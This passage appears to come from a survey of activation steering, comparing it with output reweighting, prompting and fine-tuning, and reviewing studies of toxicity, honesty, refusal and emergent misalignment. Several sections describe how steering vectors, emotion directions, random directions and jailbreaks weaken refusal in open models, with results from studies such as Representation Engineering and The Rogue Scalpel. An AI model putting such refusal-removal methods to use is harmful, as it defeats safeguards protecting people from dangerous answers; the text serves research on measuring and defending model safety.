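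"Plug and Play Language Models" also compares PPLM with CTRL, which it treats as a strong baseline. CTRL is a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained from the start to respond to labels such as "Politics". PPLM did about as well, scoring 56.0% to CTRL's 50.0% on the five topics both could handle and 70.0% to CTRL's 76.7% on sentiment. This is more impressive than outperforming weighted decoding, because it suggests that activation changes in a small existing model can replace a lot of specialised training.

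### Better output methods overtake it

Three methods from 2020 and 2021 returned to output reweighting and improved on earlier attempts. All three need only the next-token probabilities of the model they control.

The simplest repair was to look further ahead. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute. If $x_{1:i}$ is the text up to token $i$, Bayes' rule gives

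$$P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto P(a \mid x_{1:i})\,P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

The last factor is the original model's prediction, and the one before it comes from the classifier. To save time, the software applies the formula only to the 200 most likely tokens. In one example about space, the method produced the phrase "mysterious ship". "Ship" wasn't on the topic's word list, but it made "Earth", which was on the list, much more likely to appear a few words later. An output change can therefore also favour related words, provided the weights reflect which words are related. This undermines most of the explanation Dathathri and colleagues gave for their own method's success.

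Yang and Klein then repeated the PPLM topic test with the same seven topics and 20 openings. To keep the comparison fair, they left out PPLM's final step of selecting the best text. Raters found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's, and rated FUDGE slightly higher for fluency. Generating all 420 texts took 15 minutes with FUDGE and a few hours with PPLM. In a separate comparison, a basic form of weighted decoding reached 49%, about the same as PPLM, but its texts scored poorly for fluency (2.50 out of 5, compared with 4.05 for PPLM) because they often just repeated the listed words.

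On a harder task, completing rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's first lines, FUDGE passed an automatic check of metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, while PPLM never did. Shakespeare's own couplets passed only 45% of the time because the check doesn't account for his pronunciation. Yang and Klein suspect that information about rhyme and metre is hard to extract from GPT-2's last layer, which PPLM's classifiers use as input. If so, PPLM failed because its classifiers were bad, and the result shows little about whether changing activations could have worked with better ones.

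In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a small language model to write in either of two styles depending on a label, such as positive or negative. For every possible next token, the software compares the probabilities that this model gives under the two labels. The comparison measures how strongly each token signals a positive tone, and a token that is equally likely under both labels signals neither tone. The software uses this measure to reweight the predictions of a larger model.

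The researchers tested this by having a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters continue the openings of 50 book chapters. On a positivity scale from 1 to 5, the unmodified model's texts averaged 3.18. GeDi and PPLM were similarly good at making the text more positive, with averages of 3.65 and 3.53, but GeDi was clearly better at making it negative, with an average of 1.98 against PPLM's 2.62. GeDi was also much faster, taking 0.095 seconds per token compared with 3.1 for PPLM and 0.060 for the unmodified model.

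The third method is the closest to plain arithmetic on logits. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on text with a wanted attribute (the expert) and another on text with the opposite attribute (the anti-expert). If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, the next-token probabilities become

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\right)$$

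Liu and colleagues tested their method, DExperts, on neutral openings that GPT-2 continued positively half the time. When the aim was positive text, an automatic classifier judged 94% of the continuations positive with DExperts and 53% with PPLM. When the aim was negative text, the positive share fell to 4% with DExperts but only to 39% with PPLM. PPLM's output also sometimes degenerated completely, which pulled its average fluency far below that of the other methods. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* later used the DExperts formula to carry over instruction training.

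So the advantage that activation changes seemed to have in 2019 had disappeared within two years. But the methods that did better also relied on larger extra models. DExperts needs two extra language models and GeDi needs one, while PPLM's sentiment control needs only a classifier with roughly 1,000 parameters per attribute. Most of the improvement probably comes from identifying more accurately which words suit the attribute, and it may matter less whether a method uses that information to change the activations or the output. These results also provide little evidence about steering vectors, which change activations as PPLM does but differ in their method and the amount of computation they need.

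The experiments showed that reweighting a model's outputs requires less access than changing its activations. Liu and colleagues applied their method to a small version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's public interface, which at the time returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used PPLM on that model, because PPLM requires reading and changing the model's stored keys and values.

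### Removing toxic text, and the reverse

Dathathri and colleagues also tested PPLM on the safety task of reducing toxic text. They trained a one-layer toxicity classifier on labelled public comments and moved GPT-2's activations against the classifier's gradient, so that each step lowered the toxicity score. Four volunteers labelled the resulting texts as toxic or not.

Some of the prompts were adversarial triggers, strings of words and fragments that other researchers had found with an automated search for text that made GPT-2 write racist output. Across ten triggers, with 50 continuations for each, 63.6% of the unmodified model's continuations were toxic, compared with 4.6% with PPLM. PPLM lowered the rate for every trigger, and the highest remaining rate was 12%.

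Ordinary prompts gave mixed results. The researchers used three, each only the name of an ethnic or religious group, again with 50 texts for each. Toxicity fell from 10% to 6% with one prompt and from 12% to 4% with another, but rose from 8% to 10% with the third. None of these changes was statistically significant. Only 4 to 6 texts per prompt were toxic to begin with, so a sample of 50 was unlikely to show a moderate effect in either direction.

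Liu and colleagues tested the same thing on a much larger scale in 2021. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic openings, but used only 1,000 openings for PPLM because it requires so much computation. They used an automatic classifier to measure how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. Perplexity in the table measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower values mean more fluent writing.

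| Method | Chance of a toxic text in 25 attempts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

In Liu and colleagues' test, PPLM made the text less fluent and didn't clearly help. The earlier drop from 63.6% to 4.6% was measured under very different conditions. Triggers had pushed GPT-2 into producing toxic text most of the time, so there was a large and consistent effect to undo. The later test used innocuous openings and counted the worst of 25 texts. It also used a larger GPT-2, for which PPLM's classifier had to be retrained. The two studies overlap on ordinary prompts, where neither found a clear benefit.

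All of these detoxification methods depend on people's labels of what counts as toxic. Liu and colleagues warned in 2021 that toxicity classifiers overestimate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity or was written by members of racial minorities. Steering a model away from text that such a classifier rates as toxic would therefore also steer it away from some ordinary writing in minority dialects, a harm that these numbers don't measure. The same bias affects automatic evaluation, which would score this loss as an improvement, so Liu and colleagues also asked human raters. The raters chose DExperts as less toxic more often than they chose any of the alternatives.

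Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that nearly the same mechanism could make a model's language more toxic. This is mathematically plausible, because a gradient that can be used to lower a score can also be used to raise it. The researchers regarded such possibilities as inherent in general-purpose technologies like machine learning, and judged that their work created more value than risk. They reported no measurements of the harmful use, so their judgement rests on the general argument.

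However, that argument doesn't depend on activations. Liu and colleagues wrote that any controllable detoxification method carries a risk of dual use, such as automatically generating hateful text. Yang and Klein gave a similar warning about strong methods of controlling text. Output-level changes can also weaken the safeguards of models that have had safety training. GPT-2 had no such safeguards, so the experiments described so far concern control over a trait in general, and evidence on refusal has to come from later models.

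### Steering compared with prompting

*Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared steering with prompting on Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model with safety training. The model refused all 500 bluntly worded requests in a standard set of harmful requests, so the researchers had another language model reword them to look less suspicious, and held out 100 for testing. With no intervention, Llama answered 39% of the reworded requests or indicated that it would. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether this share depends on who the model takes the user to be.

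The researchers tested prompts by putting about 100 statements, such as "I value intellectual integrity", in front of each request. The statements described the user as curious, altruistic, selfish, law-abiding and so on. For steering, they computed a vector for each type of user and added or subtracted it. Statements that made the user sound bad mostly lowered the response rate, but those that made the user sound good mostly didn't raise it, and only "curious" produced a significant increase. The researchers speculate that the model discounts users' claims about their own virtue. Steering both raised and lowered the response rate. Subtracting the vector for a selfish user produced the largest increase, from 39% to 52%.

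The researchers then tried to reduce refusal directly. Instructions to answer every request had almost no effect, which is what safety training should achieve. Steering against refusal worked slightly better, raising the response rate from 39% to about 42%, a relative increase of 7.7%.

This seems hard to reconcile with the large effect that Arditi and colleagues got by erasing the refusal direction. The results probably differ because the researchers used different vectors and applied them differently. Ghandeharioun and colleagues built theirs from questions about whether the model was inclined to respond, rather than from harmful and harmless requests, and they changed only one layer. A vector labelled a refusal vector may not capture what determines whether the model refuses.

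More worryingly, a change aimed at the model's representation of the user had about four times the effect of one aimed at refusal. To find out why, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a technique that has a model describe its own internal representations in words. Under some of the effective personas, the model interpreted a dangerous request more charitably. Screening steering vectors for their effect on refusal would therefore have to include vectors that seem unrelated to it. In the same study, the geometry of a persona's vector predicted its effect on refusal before anyone ran the model with it, which could make such screening somewhat easier.

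About a tenth of the reworded requests had lost their harmful meaning, so they served as an accidental control group. Steering left the model's answers to these mostly unchanged. The identity statements made the model refuse more of them too, so the prompts were a weaker and less precise way to adjust refusal than steering.

This is weaker evidence about steering and prompting in general than the headline result suggests. The prompts were plain statements and instructions, and nobody optimised them to defeat safety training as people do with jailbreak prompts. For steering, the researchers could choose from 18 layers, and they reported the one that worked best. The scoring was also rough. Another language model counted any sign of willingness as a response, whether or not a useful answer followed, and human raters given the same task agreed only moderately (0.415 on a scale where 0 is chance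 and 1 is perfect agreement). Such a measure could easily produce a rise of three requests in 100 by accident. The rise of 13 is more convincing, although it is the best result from many combinations of persona and layer.

Another test supports the idea that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place. When the researchers let the model skip some of its later layers for only the first token of a reply, the response rate reached 56%. This figure is inflated because they counted a request as answered if any of the layers they tried produced an answer. Still, the result agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training has most of its effect at the start of a reply.

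### Steering compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the main alternative to changing activations for anyone who has a model's weights. The most direct comparison of the two concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on unsafe examples from one narrow area makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. In the standard example, a model trained to give users code with security holes, without telling them, may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

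Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering can also cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same coding requests, and used the average difference between their activations as the steering vector. They then added a multiple of this vector to the original model's activations and gave it harmful requests from two standard tests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300). They counted replies that one language model judged both harmful and coherent.

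The original Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, gave no such replies on either test. After fine-tuning, it gave them to 19.81% of StrongREJECT requests and 28.67% of HEx-PHI requests. With steering, the figures were 23.32% and 35.33%. The table shows the StrongREJECT results for all six models in the study.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
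| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00% | 19.81% | 23.32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32% | 13.42% | 19.81% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.00% | 11.50% | 18.21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60% | 21.73% | 57.51% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.88% | 1.92% | 11.18% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.24% | 0.64% | 20.45% |

Steering was ahead in every row and in all six comparisons on HEx-PHI. The steered models' harmful replies also stayed closer to the question. The fine-tuned models often brought irrelevant programming into their answers, and the steered models did so less. The steered Qwen3.5-27B answered some requests that the fine-tuned version refused.

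For Qwen3.5-27B, the lead is small, at 11 of 313 replies on StrongREJECT. Steering reached 33.55% in a separate test of the same model with the same strength and layers, so results for steering alone vary by more than the gap between steering and fine-tuning. The main comparison also uses the range of layers that did best among those the researchers tried on StrongREJECT. Part of the lead may come from the scoring, since an answer full of stray code is more likely to fail the coherence test. The much larger gaps for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3.1-8B are harder to explain in these ways.

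These results do not show that steering is inherently more powerful than fine-tuning, because steering added a multiple of the activation difference that fine-tuning produced. When Cao and colleagues added the difference at its natural size, in another test on Qwen3.5-27B, only one reply in 313 was both harmful and coherent. Shih and colleagues saw the same pattern on their harmless tasks. Misalignment peaked at 37% at a medium strength and fell to zero at the highest, where only four of the 313 replies made sense. A test that counted only harmful answers would have rated that broken model as safe.

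Whether this is emergent misalignment is also debatable. The earlier work that Cao and colleagues build on distinguishes emergent misalignment from a jailbreak, because a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of direct harmful requests, so the study mostly measures weakened refusal across many kinds of harm. That is serious, but it doesn't establish that the steered models had taken on broadly bad aims or attitudes.

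A control experiment shows that the content of the vector matters. Cao and colleagues repeated the process on Qwen3.5-27B with secure code. Steering with the resulting vector produced no harmful replies on either test. Nearly all the replies were coherent, so a breakdown in the model doesn't explain the lack of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on the same code produced harmful replies at rates of 9.90% on StrongREJECT and 15.00% on HEx-PHI. In this case, steering was the safer method for a developer with innocent intentions.

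The results give only limited support to the claim that steering makes it easier to get round safety training. Cao and colleagues first had to assemble thousands of examples and fine-tune a model on them. Anyone who does this already has a misaligned model, and computing the vector takes additional work. Once the vector exists, however, anyone who runs the same model can apply it, remove it or change its strength without further training. For Qwen3.5-27B, the vector is about 20,000 numbers, compared with 27 billion in the model. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend that safety evaluations cover the steering that a deployed system uses as well as its weights.

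Fine-tuning may not always be necessary. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan, who optimised vectors directly to make a model write vulnerable code and found that the vectors also led it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This approach would remove the step that takes the most computation, though optimising a vector still requires an example of the unwanted behaviour, access to the weights and some computation.

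## Representation engineering experiments that push the same traits both ways

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou and colleagues applied one method to honesty, harmfulness, emotion, power-seeking and several other traits. Some of their changes made a model safer and others made it less safe, so the results give a rough check on whether access to activations helps defenders and attackers equally. The experiments used Llama 2 chat models and Vicuna, two families of open chat models from 2023. These are far weaker than the models of 2026, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact numbers.

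### Finding a direction for honesty

Zou and colleagues call their method linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. For honesty, they start with a set of true statements. The model processes each statement twice, once under an instruction to speak as an honest person and once as a dishonest one. The researchers record the activations at each token of the statement and subtract one set from the other, which gives a collection of difference vectors $d_i$. Because the statement is the same both times, these differences should mostly reflect the instruction.

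They then fit a single direction to these differences with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which a set of points varies most:

$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_i \left(u \cdot (d_i - \bar{d})\right)^2$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference. Subtracting it causes a problem, because it removes what consistently separates the honest versions from the dishonest ones. Suppose the only two differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA would pick the second axis, which is noise. Zou and colleagues avoid this by reversing the sign of every other difference. The two vectors become (3, 1) and (−3, 1), their average is (0, 1), and what remains after subtraction varies only along the first axis. PCA finds a line but doesn't show which end of it is honest, so a few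 labelled examples are used to determine the sign.

The choice of technique can matter in practice. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) built refusal directions using averaging, PCA and a relative of PCA that skips the centring step. On Llama-3.1-8B, all but PCA gave effective control. PCA may have failed because of the centring problem, since they don't describe reversing any signs.

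The honesty score is the dot product of the honesty direction and a new activation. It distinguished held-out honest examples from dishonest ones with over 90% accuracy. Zou and colleagues also built a lie detector by adding up the scores from 20 middle layers, and tried it on a story about a student whose teacher has lost the gradebook. The detector responded when the model claimed a B+ instead of a D−, but also when the model merely discussed lying, such as in a remark that a higher grade would raise suspicion. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage. These scores seem to reflect the subject of a text as well as what the model is doing.

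A direction that detects a trait well may also do little to change it. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of fitting a direction for one concept, how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression, a common type of probe, classified situations most accurately, yet adding or subtracting its direction hardly changed the model's text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) similarly found that, across 50 behaviours, the distance between the activations for positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked.

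### Writing the direction back

Zou and colleagues use three operations to change an activation $h$ with a direction $v$ and a strength $m$:

$$h' = h \pm m\,v$$

$$h' = h + m\,\mathrm{sign}(h \cdot v)\,v$$

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$$

The first operation, adding, is ordinary steering. The second, conditional adding, pushes each activation further towards whichever side it is already on. The third projects the direction out, which is the operation Arditi and colleagues later used to erase refusal. If $v$ is (1, 0) and $m$ is 1, adding turns an activation of (−0.5, 2) into (0.5, 2), conditional adding turns it into (−1.5, 2), and projecting out turns it into (0, 2). For harmfulness, plain adding makes every request look more dangerous, while conditional adding makes dangerous requests look more dangerous and innocent ones more innocent.

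A fixed vector pushes every input the same way. The researchers also tried a "contrast vector" tailored to each input. While the model was in use, they ran each input under two opposite instructions and added the difference between the resulting activations. This method more than triples the computation.

The third option trains the change into the weights. Zou and colleagues attach small trainable matrices to the model and adjust them until its activations match the ones that steering would have produced. If $c$ is the contrast vector and $\alpha$ its strength, training reduces

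$$\lVert h_{\text{trained}} - (h + \alpha\,c) \rVert$$

over the tokens of the reply. Afterwards the small matrices can merge into the original weights, which makes the change an ordinary weight edit, and the model runs at its normal speed.

### Honesty and refusal under attack

Zou and colleagues measured the effect of the honesty direction on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which the model gets credit when it gives the correct option a higher likelihood than any wrong one. Changing Llama 2's activations raised its score, but telling it to be more truthful did not.

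| Change made | Llama 2 7B chat | Llama 2 13B chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Fixed honesty vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Change trained into the weights | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector for each input | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The last row contains the paper's best-known result, a gain of 18.1 percentage points for the 13B model. The contrast vector came from instructions to answer truthfully or untruthfully, although similar instructions had failed as prompts. So the difference between the two prompts carried information that the model didn't use when given either prompt alone.

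Zou and colleagues interpret the gain as an increase in honesty. They distinguish a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it internally represents as true, even if that is wrong. Reading a truthfulness direction picked the right answer more often than the models' own likelihoods did, at about 70% versus 30% for the 70B model. The researchers took the gap to mean that the model often represented the correct answer internally but gave another. That is plausible, but the test only ranks prewritten answers, and a model can assign a higher likelihood to a familiar phrase without lying.

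The paper demonstrates the push toward dishonesty with examples. When the researchers subtracted the honesty vector, a model that had correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain placed it in the United States. When they added the vector, a model told to lie gave the right answer. The paper has no score for the dishonest direction, so it shows that the push works both ways on some questions but not that it works equally well in both directions.

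The refusal experiment tested Vicuna-13B with two kinds of jailbreak, one written by a person and one found by an automated search. The first got past Vicuna's safety training about half the time, and the second nearly always. The researchers had fitted a harmfulness direction to 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests, and under both attacks it still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy. So the jailbreaks did not work by making the model represent harmful requests as harmless. This result anticipated the later finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

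If the model's activations already represent the danger, amplifying that signal might restore the refusal. Zou and colleagues tested this with conditional adding on 500 new requests, half of them harmful.

| Type of request | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless requests followed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 99% → 99% | 94% → 88% |
| Hand-written jailbreak | 65% → 84% | 98% → 96% |
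| Automated jailbreak | 16% → 83% | 98% → 92% |

This is a large improvement, particularly against the automated attack, but the model also refused more harmless requests when there was no attack (12%, up from 6%). Plain adding did a little worse. With it, the model refused 78% and 81% of the harmful requests under the two jailbreaks, and followed 86% of harmless requests when there was no attack. Both jailbreaks were fixed strings. The experiment didn't test an attacker who could search for a new one with the protection switched on, and such an attacker might do better.

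### Happiness and harmful requests

The same paper shows that pushing a model toward an emotion can weaken its safety training. Zou and colleagues used more than 1,200 short scenarios, written by GPT-4 to evoke six emotions, to find a direction for each emotion in Llama 2 13B chat. They then gave the model 500 harmful requests while pushing it along two of these directions. It complied with all 500 when they added happiness, and with none when they added sadness or didn't push it at all.

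None of this targeted refusal, so an operator who only wanted a warmer tone might accidentally weaken refusal in the same way.

It is less clear what the 100% means. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided that a reply complied, and it doesn't report whether the replies were accurate, complete or coherent. In the one example it prints, the cheerful model responds with great enthusiasm to a request for help with a killing, but the excerpt ends before any instruction appears. The figure therefore shows that the model stopped refusing, but not that it gave dangerous information. Pushing an emotion hard enough to produce capital letters and exclamations could easily damage the content of the replies. Later studies score coherence separately, and by their standard the 100% is an upper limit on the share of usable harmful answers.

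The result for sadness is even harder to interpret. Compliance started at 0%, so the experiment could not have shown sadness lowering it. The sadness vector is also separate from the happiness vector, not its negative. A proper test of the reverse push would subtract the happiness vector from the activations of a model that already complied with some of the requests.

Zou and colleagues compare their finding with psychological studies in which people in a good mood were more willing to grant requests, and they suggest that the model tracks its own emotions. A more mundane explanation is that a strong push towards cheerful language makes an apologetic opening unlikely. Llama 2's refusals nearly always open with an apology or "I cannot", and safety training has most of its effect on the first few tokens, so removing that opening could be enough to prevent a refusal. A push towards sadness would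 favour apologies and leave refusal intact. The paper's example of a sad reply does begin with an apology, but a single example is weak evidence.

### Power-seeking in text games and the risk sheet

Zou and colleagues pushed models' activations both ways along one direction for power-seeking and immorality, and measured both results. They trained each change into the weights of two Llama 2 models and averaged the scores over 30 games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. These text adventures record how often a player gains power over others or behaves immorally.

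| Model | Change | Game reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | Towards the traits | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| | Away from the traits | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | Towards the traits | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| | Away from the traits | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Every score moved in the expected direction, but by very different amounts. In the 13B model, pushing towards the traits raised the power score by 0.1 and the immorality score by 1.0, which may be due to chance, while pushing away lowered them by 5.5 and 4.2. Only the 7B model became noticeably more immoral when pushed towards the traits. Pushing away had the larger effect in three of the four comparisons, and it reduced the game reward by no more than 0.1. The training instructions asked for a character who was both power-seeking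 and immoral, so the experiment cannot separate the two traits.

Zou and colleagues wrote that the happiness result suggested the potential to "exploit emotional manipulation" to get round alignment. But the paper ends with a risk sheet, a standard form on which researchers assess how their work affects existential risk from AI, and it does not list misuse of the control methods as a danger. Asked how the work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer, they answered that people might worry less about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue other goals, and that this complacency could encourage companies or countries to race. The sheet mentions "intentional" risks, one of four categories, only to explain that the work addresses a different one, the risk of rogue AI systems.

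The omission is partly excusable because the form concerns existential risk, and nobody could have caused a catastrophe with a Llama 2 model steered to be cheerful. But the form also specifically covers advanced AI systems, for which a method of removing refusals would matter more. Zou and colleagues left a reverse use of their method out of their assessment even though they had measured it, whereas Dathathri and colleagues had named the reverse use of their own method in 2019 without measuring it.

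### Why a push cannot always be reversed

Reversing the sign of a steering vector often doesn't reverse its effect on behaviour, for several unrelated reasons. A method that can raise a trait therefore may not be able to lower it.

Lowering the probability of some words must raise the probability of others. In the three-token model with "rocket", "orbit" and "potato", adding (2, 0) to the hidden state makes the text more about space. Subtracting it lowers the probability of "rocket" to 0.04 but raises that of "potato" from 0.55 to 0.88, which may be an unwanted side effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a worse version of this problem in a model with a built-in layer of concepts. Some unrelated words point away from a concept, so subtracting the concept promotes them until they dominate the text. The paper's remedy is an extra change to the logits that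 suppresses only the words that express the concept.

Steering may also reduce a trait but fail to increase it. When Zou and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B the openings of famous quotations, it completed 89.3% of them word for word. Subtracting a direction for memorised text cut the rate to 47.6% when the direction came from quotations and 37.9% when it came from the first lines of books. Accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. Adding the directions also reduced recitation, to 81.6% and 84.5% respectively, slightly below the rates with random vectors. The original rate was already near the maximum, which left little room for an increase but doesn't explain the decrease.

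Removing a model's original answer is generally easier than producing a particular new one. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports attempts to replace one answer with another by editing internal features. Usually the original answer disappeared but the intended one did not appear. Random edits removed the original about as often as carefully chosen edits did. But on questions about products, random edits produced the intended answer at most 7.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for the chosen edits.

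The amount of damage can also differ between the two directions. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying a trait made the text incoherent at lower strengths, and more abruptly, than suppressing it did. This is probably because suppression moves the assistant towards the neutral prose it already writes, while amplification moves it towards an extreme persona it has rarely produced.

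Results conflict on whether steering can produce negative emotions. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on the same Qwen model. Prompts produced all six target emotions 84–96% of the time. Steering produced happiness and surprise over 92% of the time, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5% of the time. The paper suggests that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions, but this doesn't easily explain why prompts could produce them. *Angular Steering* (2025), by contrast, moved text gradually between happiness and sadness, and between anger and calm. Its method rotates the activation within a plane instead of just adding a vector to it. Steering's failure to produce some emotions may therefore be specific to one technique and one model.

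Refusal is among the easier traits to push both ways. Wang and colleagues tested whether adding directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B would make the models refuse harmless requests, and whether projecting directions out would stop them refusing. They counted only coherent replies as successes. For refusals that come from safety training, a single direction was enough to do both. They then tested refusals caused by a one-paragraph instruction to refuse everything, including innocent questions. In Llama, projecting out as many as five directions failed to stop these refusals. In Qwen, it had some effect but damaged the text. Refusals from safety training were therefore easier to remove than refusals from the instruction, at least in these two small models.

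Li and colleagues found a similar symmetry when they steered towards other behaviours and measured the effect on safety. Vectors that raised the attack success rate mostly lowered it when reversed, and those that lowered it mostly raised it. A defender who has found a harmful vector could therefore often reverse it to make the model safer, while an attacker could reverse a protective one to make attacks more likely to succeed.

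### Later work on emotion and trait vectors

Later research supports the direction of the happiness result, though not its size. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) tested steered models on a broad trustworthiness benchmark. Joy raised the success of jailbreaks, lowered refusal rates and made the models more willing to give actionable answers to restricted requests. Anger made the language more toxic, but it also modestly improved the protection of private information, perhaps because angry models give shorter replies and refuse more often. Joy had the same weakening effect when the researchers induced it with prompts, so someone without access to the activations could exploit it too.

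Strengthening an emotion also doesn't always strengthen its effect. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that behaviour could rise and then fall as an emotion grew stronger. A test at only one strength would miss this, and could find an emotion harmless when a slightly weaker or stronger push would be harmful. They also found that certain emotions improved both safety and ability.

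In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which software computes from a written description of a personality trait, and other researchers began using them to turn traits up or down. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried this on a much larger scale, testing 53 traits in the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored how strongly each trait appeared, from 0 to 100. The researchers called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering raised it by no more than 10 points, "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10, and "intractable" otherwise.

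Steering mostly brought out traits that training had discouraged. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy rose the most. All nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or ethical, were natural in both models, and steering hardly changed them. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged ten of 17 traits for a model playing a therapist to be undesirable. All ten, including premature reassurance and overstepping boundaries, were steerable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural.

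The room for change lies mostly on the undesirable side, which looks like bad news for defenders, but Zeng and colleagues only added vectors. A trait that already scores 90 can rise by at most 10 points, so it could not have counted as steerable under their definition. The experiment also doesn't show whether subtracting the vector for "ethical" would make a model less ethical. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was one of the two models under test, though its scores followed a similar pattern to those of GPT-4.1-mini on three traits in a third model.

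Bartoszcze and colleagues had warned that two vectors applied together might strengthen or cancel each other. Zeng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Two steerable traits sometimes cancelled each other, but this never happened when one of the pair was a natural trait. Testing vectors one at a time is therefore not enough for a system that combines them.

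Of the 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b, where 4 were intractable. For a further trait, "evil", the researchers could not compute a vector in the usual way because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples they needed of it playing an evil character. In effect, its safety training blocked the method. But a vector from a fine-tuned variant recovered the trait when they applied it to the original model, although some refusals still appeared in the model's written reasoning.

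## Safety tests of steering done for harmless purposes

The happiness experiment suggested that a vector meant only to change a model's mood can stop it refusing, but it covered a single model and didn't measure the quality of the answers. Since 2025, five groups have tested for the same kind of side effect more carefully. They start with open-weight models that refuse most harmful requests, steer them for a purpose unrelated to harm, and count the harmful answers the models then give. The operator controls the steering, and the person making a harmful request can only send chat messages.

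### Random directions and labelled features

The simplest vector to test is one with no meaning. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions to the activations of several open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. They tested the models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm. Without steering, the models answered none of the requests. Random steering raised the share they answered to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request.

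For the main test on all 100 requests, the researchers used 1,000 random vectors on each of three models and kept the strength moderate. Llama 3.1 8B lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. With a random vector at that strength, Llama gave harmful answers to an average of 4.6% of requests, and Qwen2.5 7B to 3.8%. Llama's rate varied widely by topic. It was 13% for requests about fraud but only 0.1% for those about sexual content or economic harm.

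Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judged the replies, counting gibberish as safe and ignoring disclaimers. Korznikov and colleagues checked 100 replies it had marked unsafe and disagreed with six. They didn't check replies it had marked safe, so the true rates of unsafe replies could be higher.

The rise in compliance may only show that steering disturbs the decision to refuse, not that activation space is full of harmful directions. The models complied with 0% of the harmful requests before steering, so any disturbance of that decision could only raise the rate. Steering that flipped decisions equally often in both directions would give the same result, because the test included only harmful requests. Still, refusal failed at strengths that hardly affected the exam score. This gives some support to the argument from untrained states, which requires refusal to carry over to unusual activations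 less well than other abilities do.

Korznikov and colleagues then tried directions that do have a meaning, taken from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

$$x \approx \sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Only a few of the numbers $z_i$ are nonzero for any one activation. Researchers call the directions $d_i$ features and label each one by the kind of text in which its $z_i$ is large. Steering with a feature means adding extra $d_i$ to the activation, which should push the output towards, for example, Portuguese or a list format.

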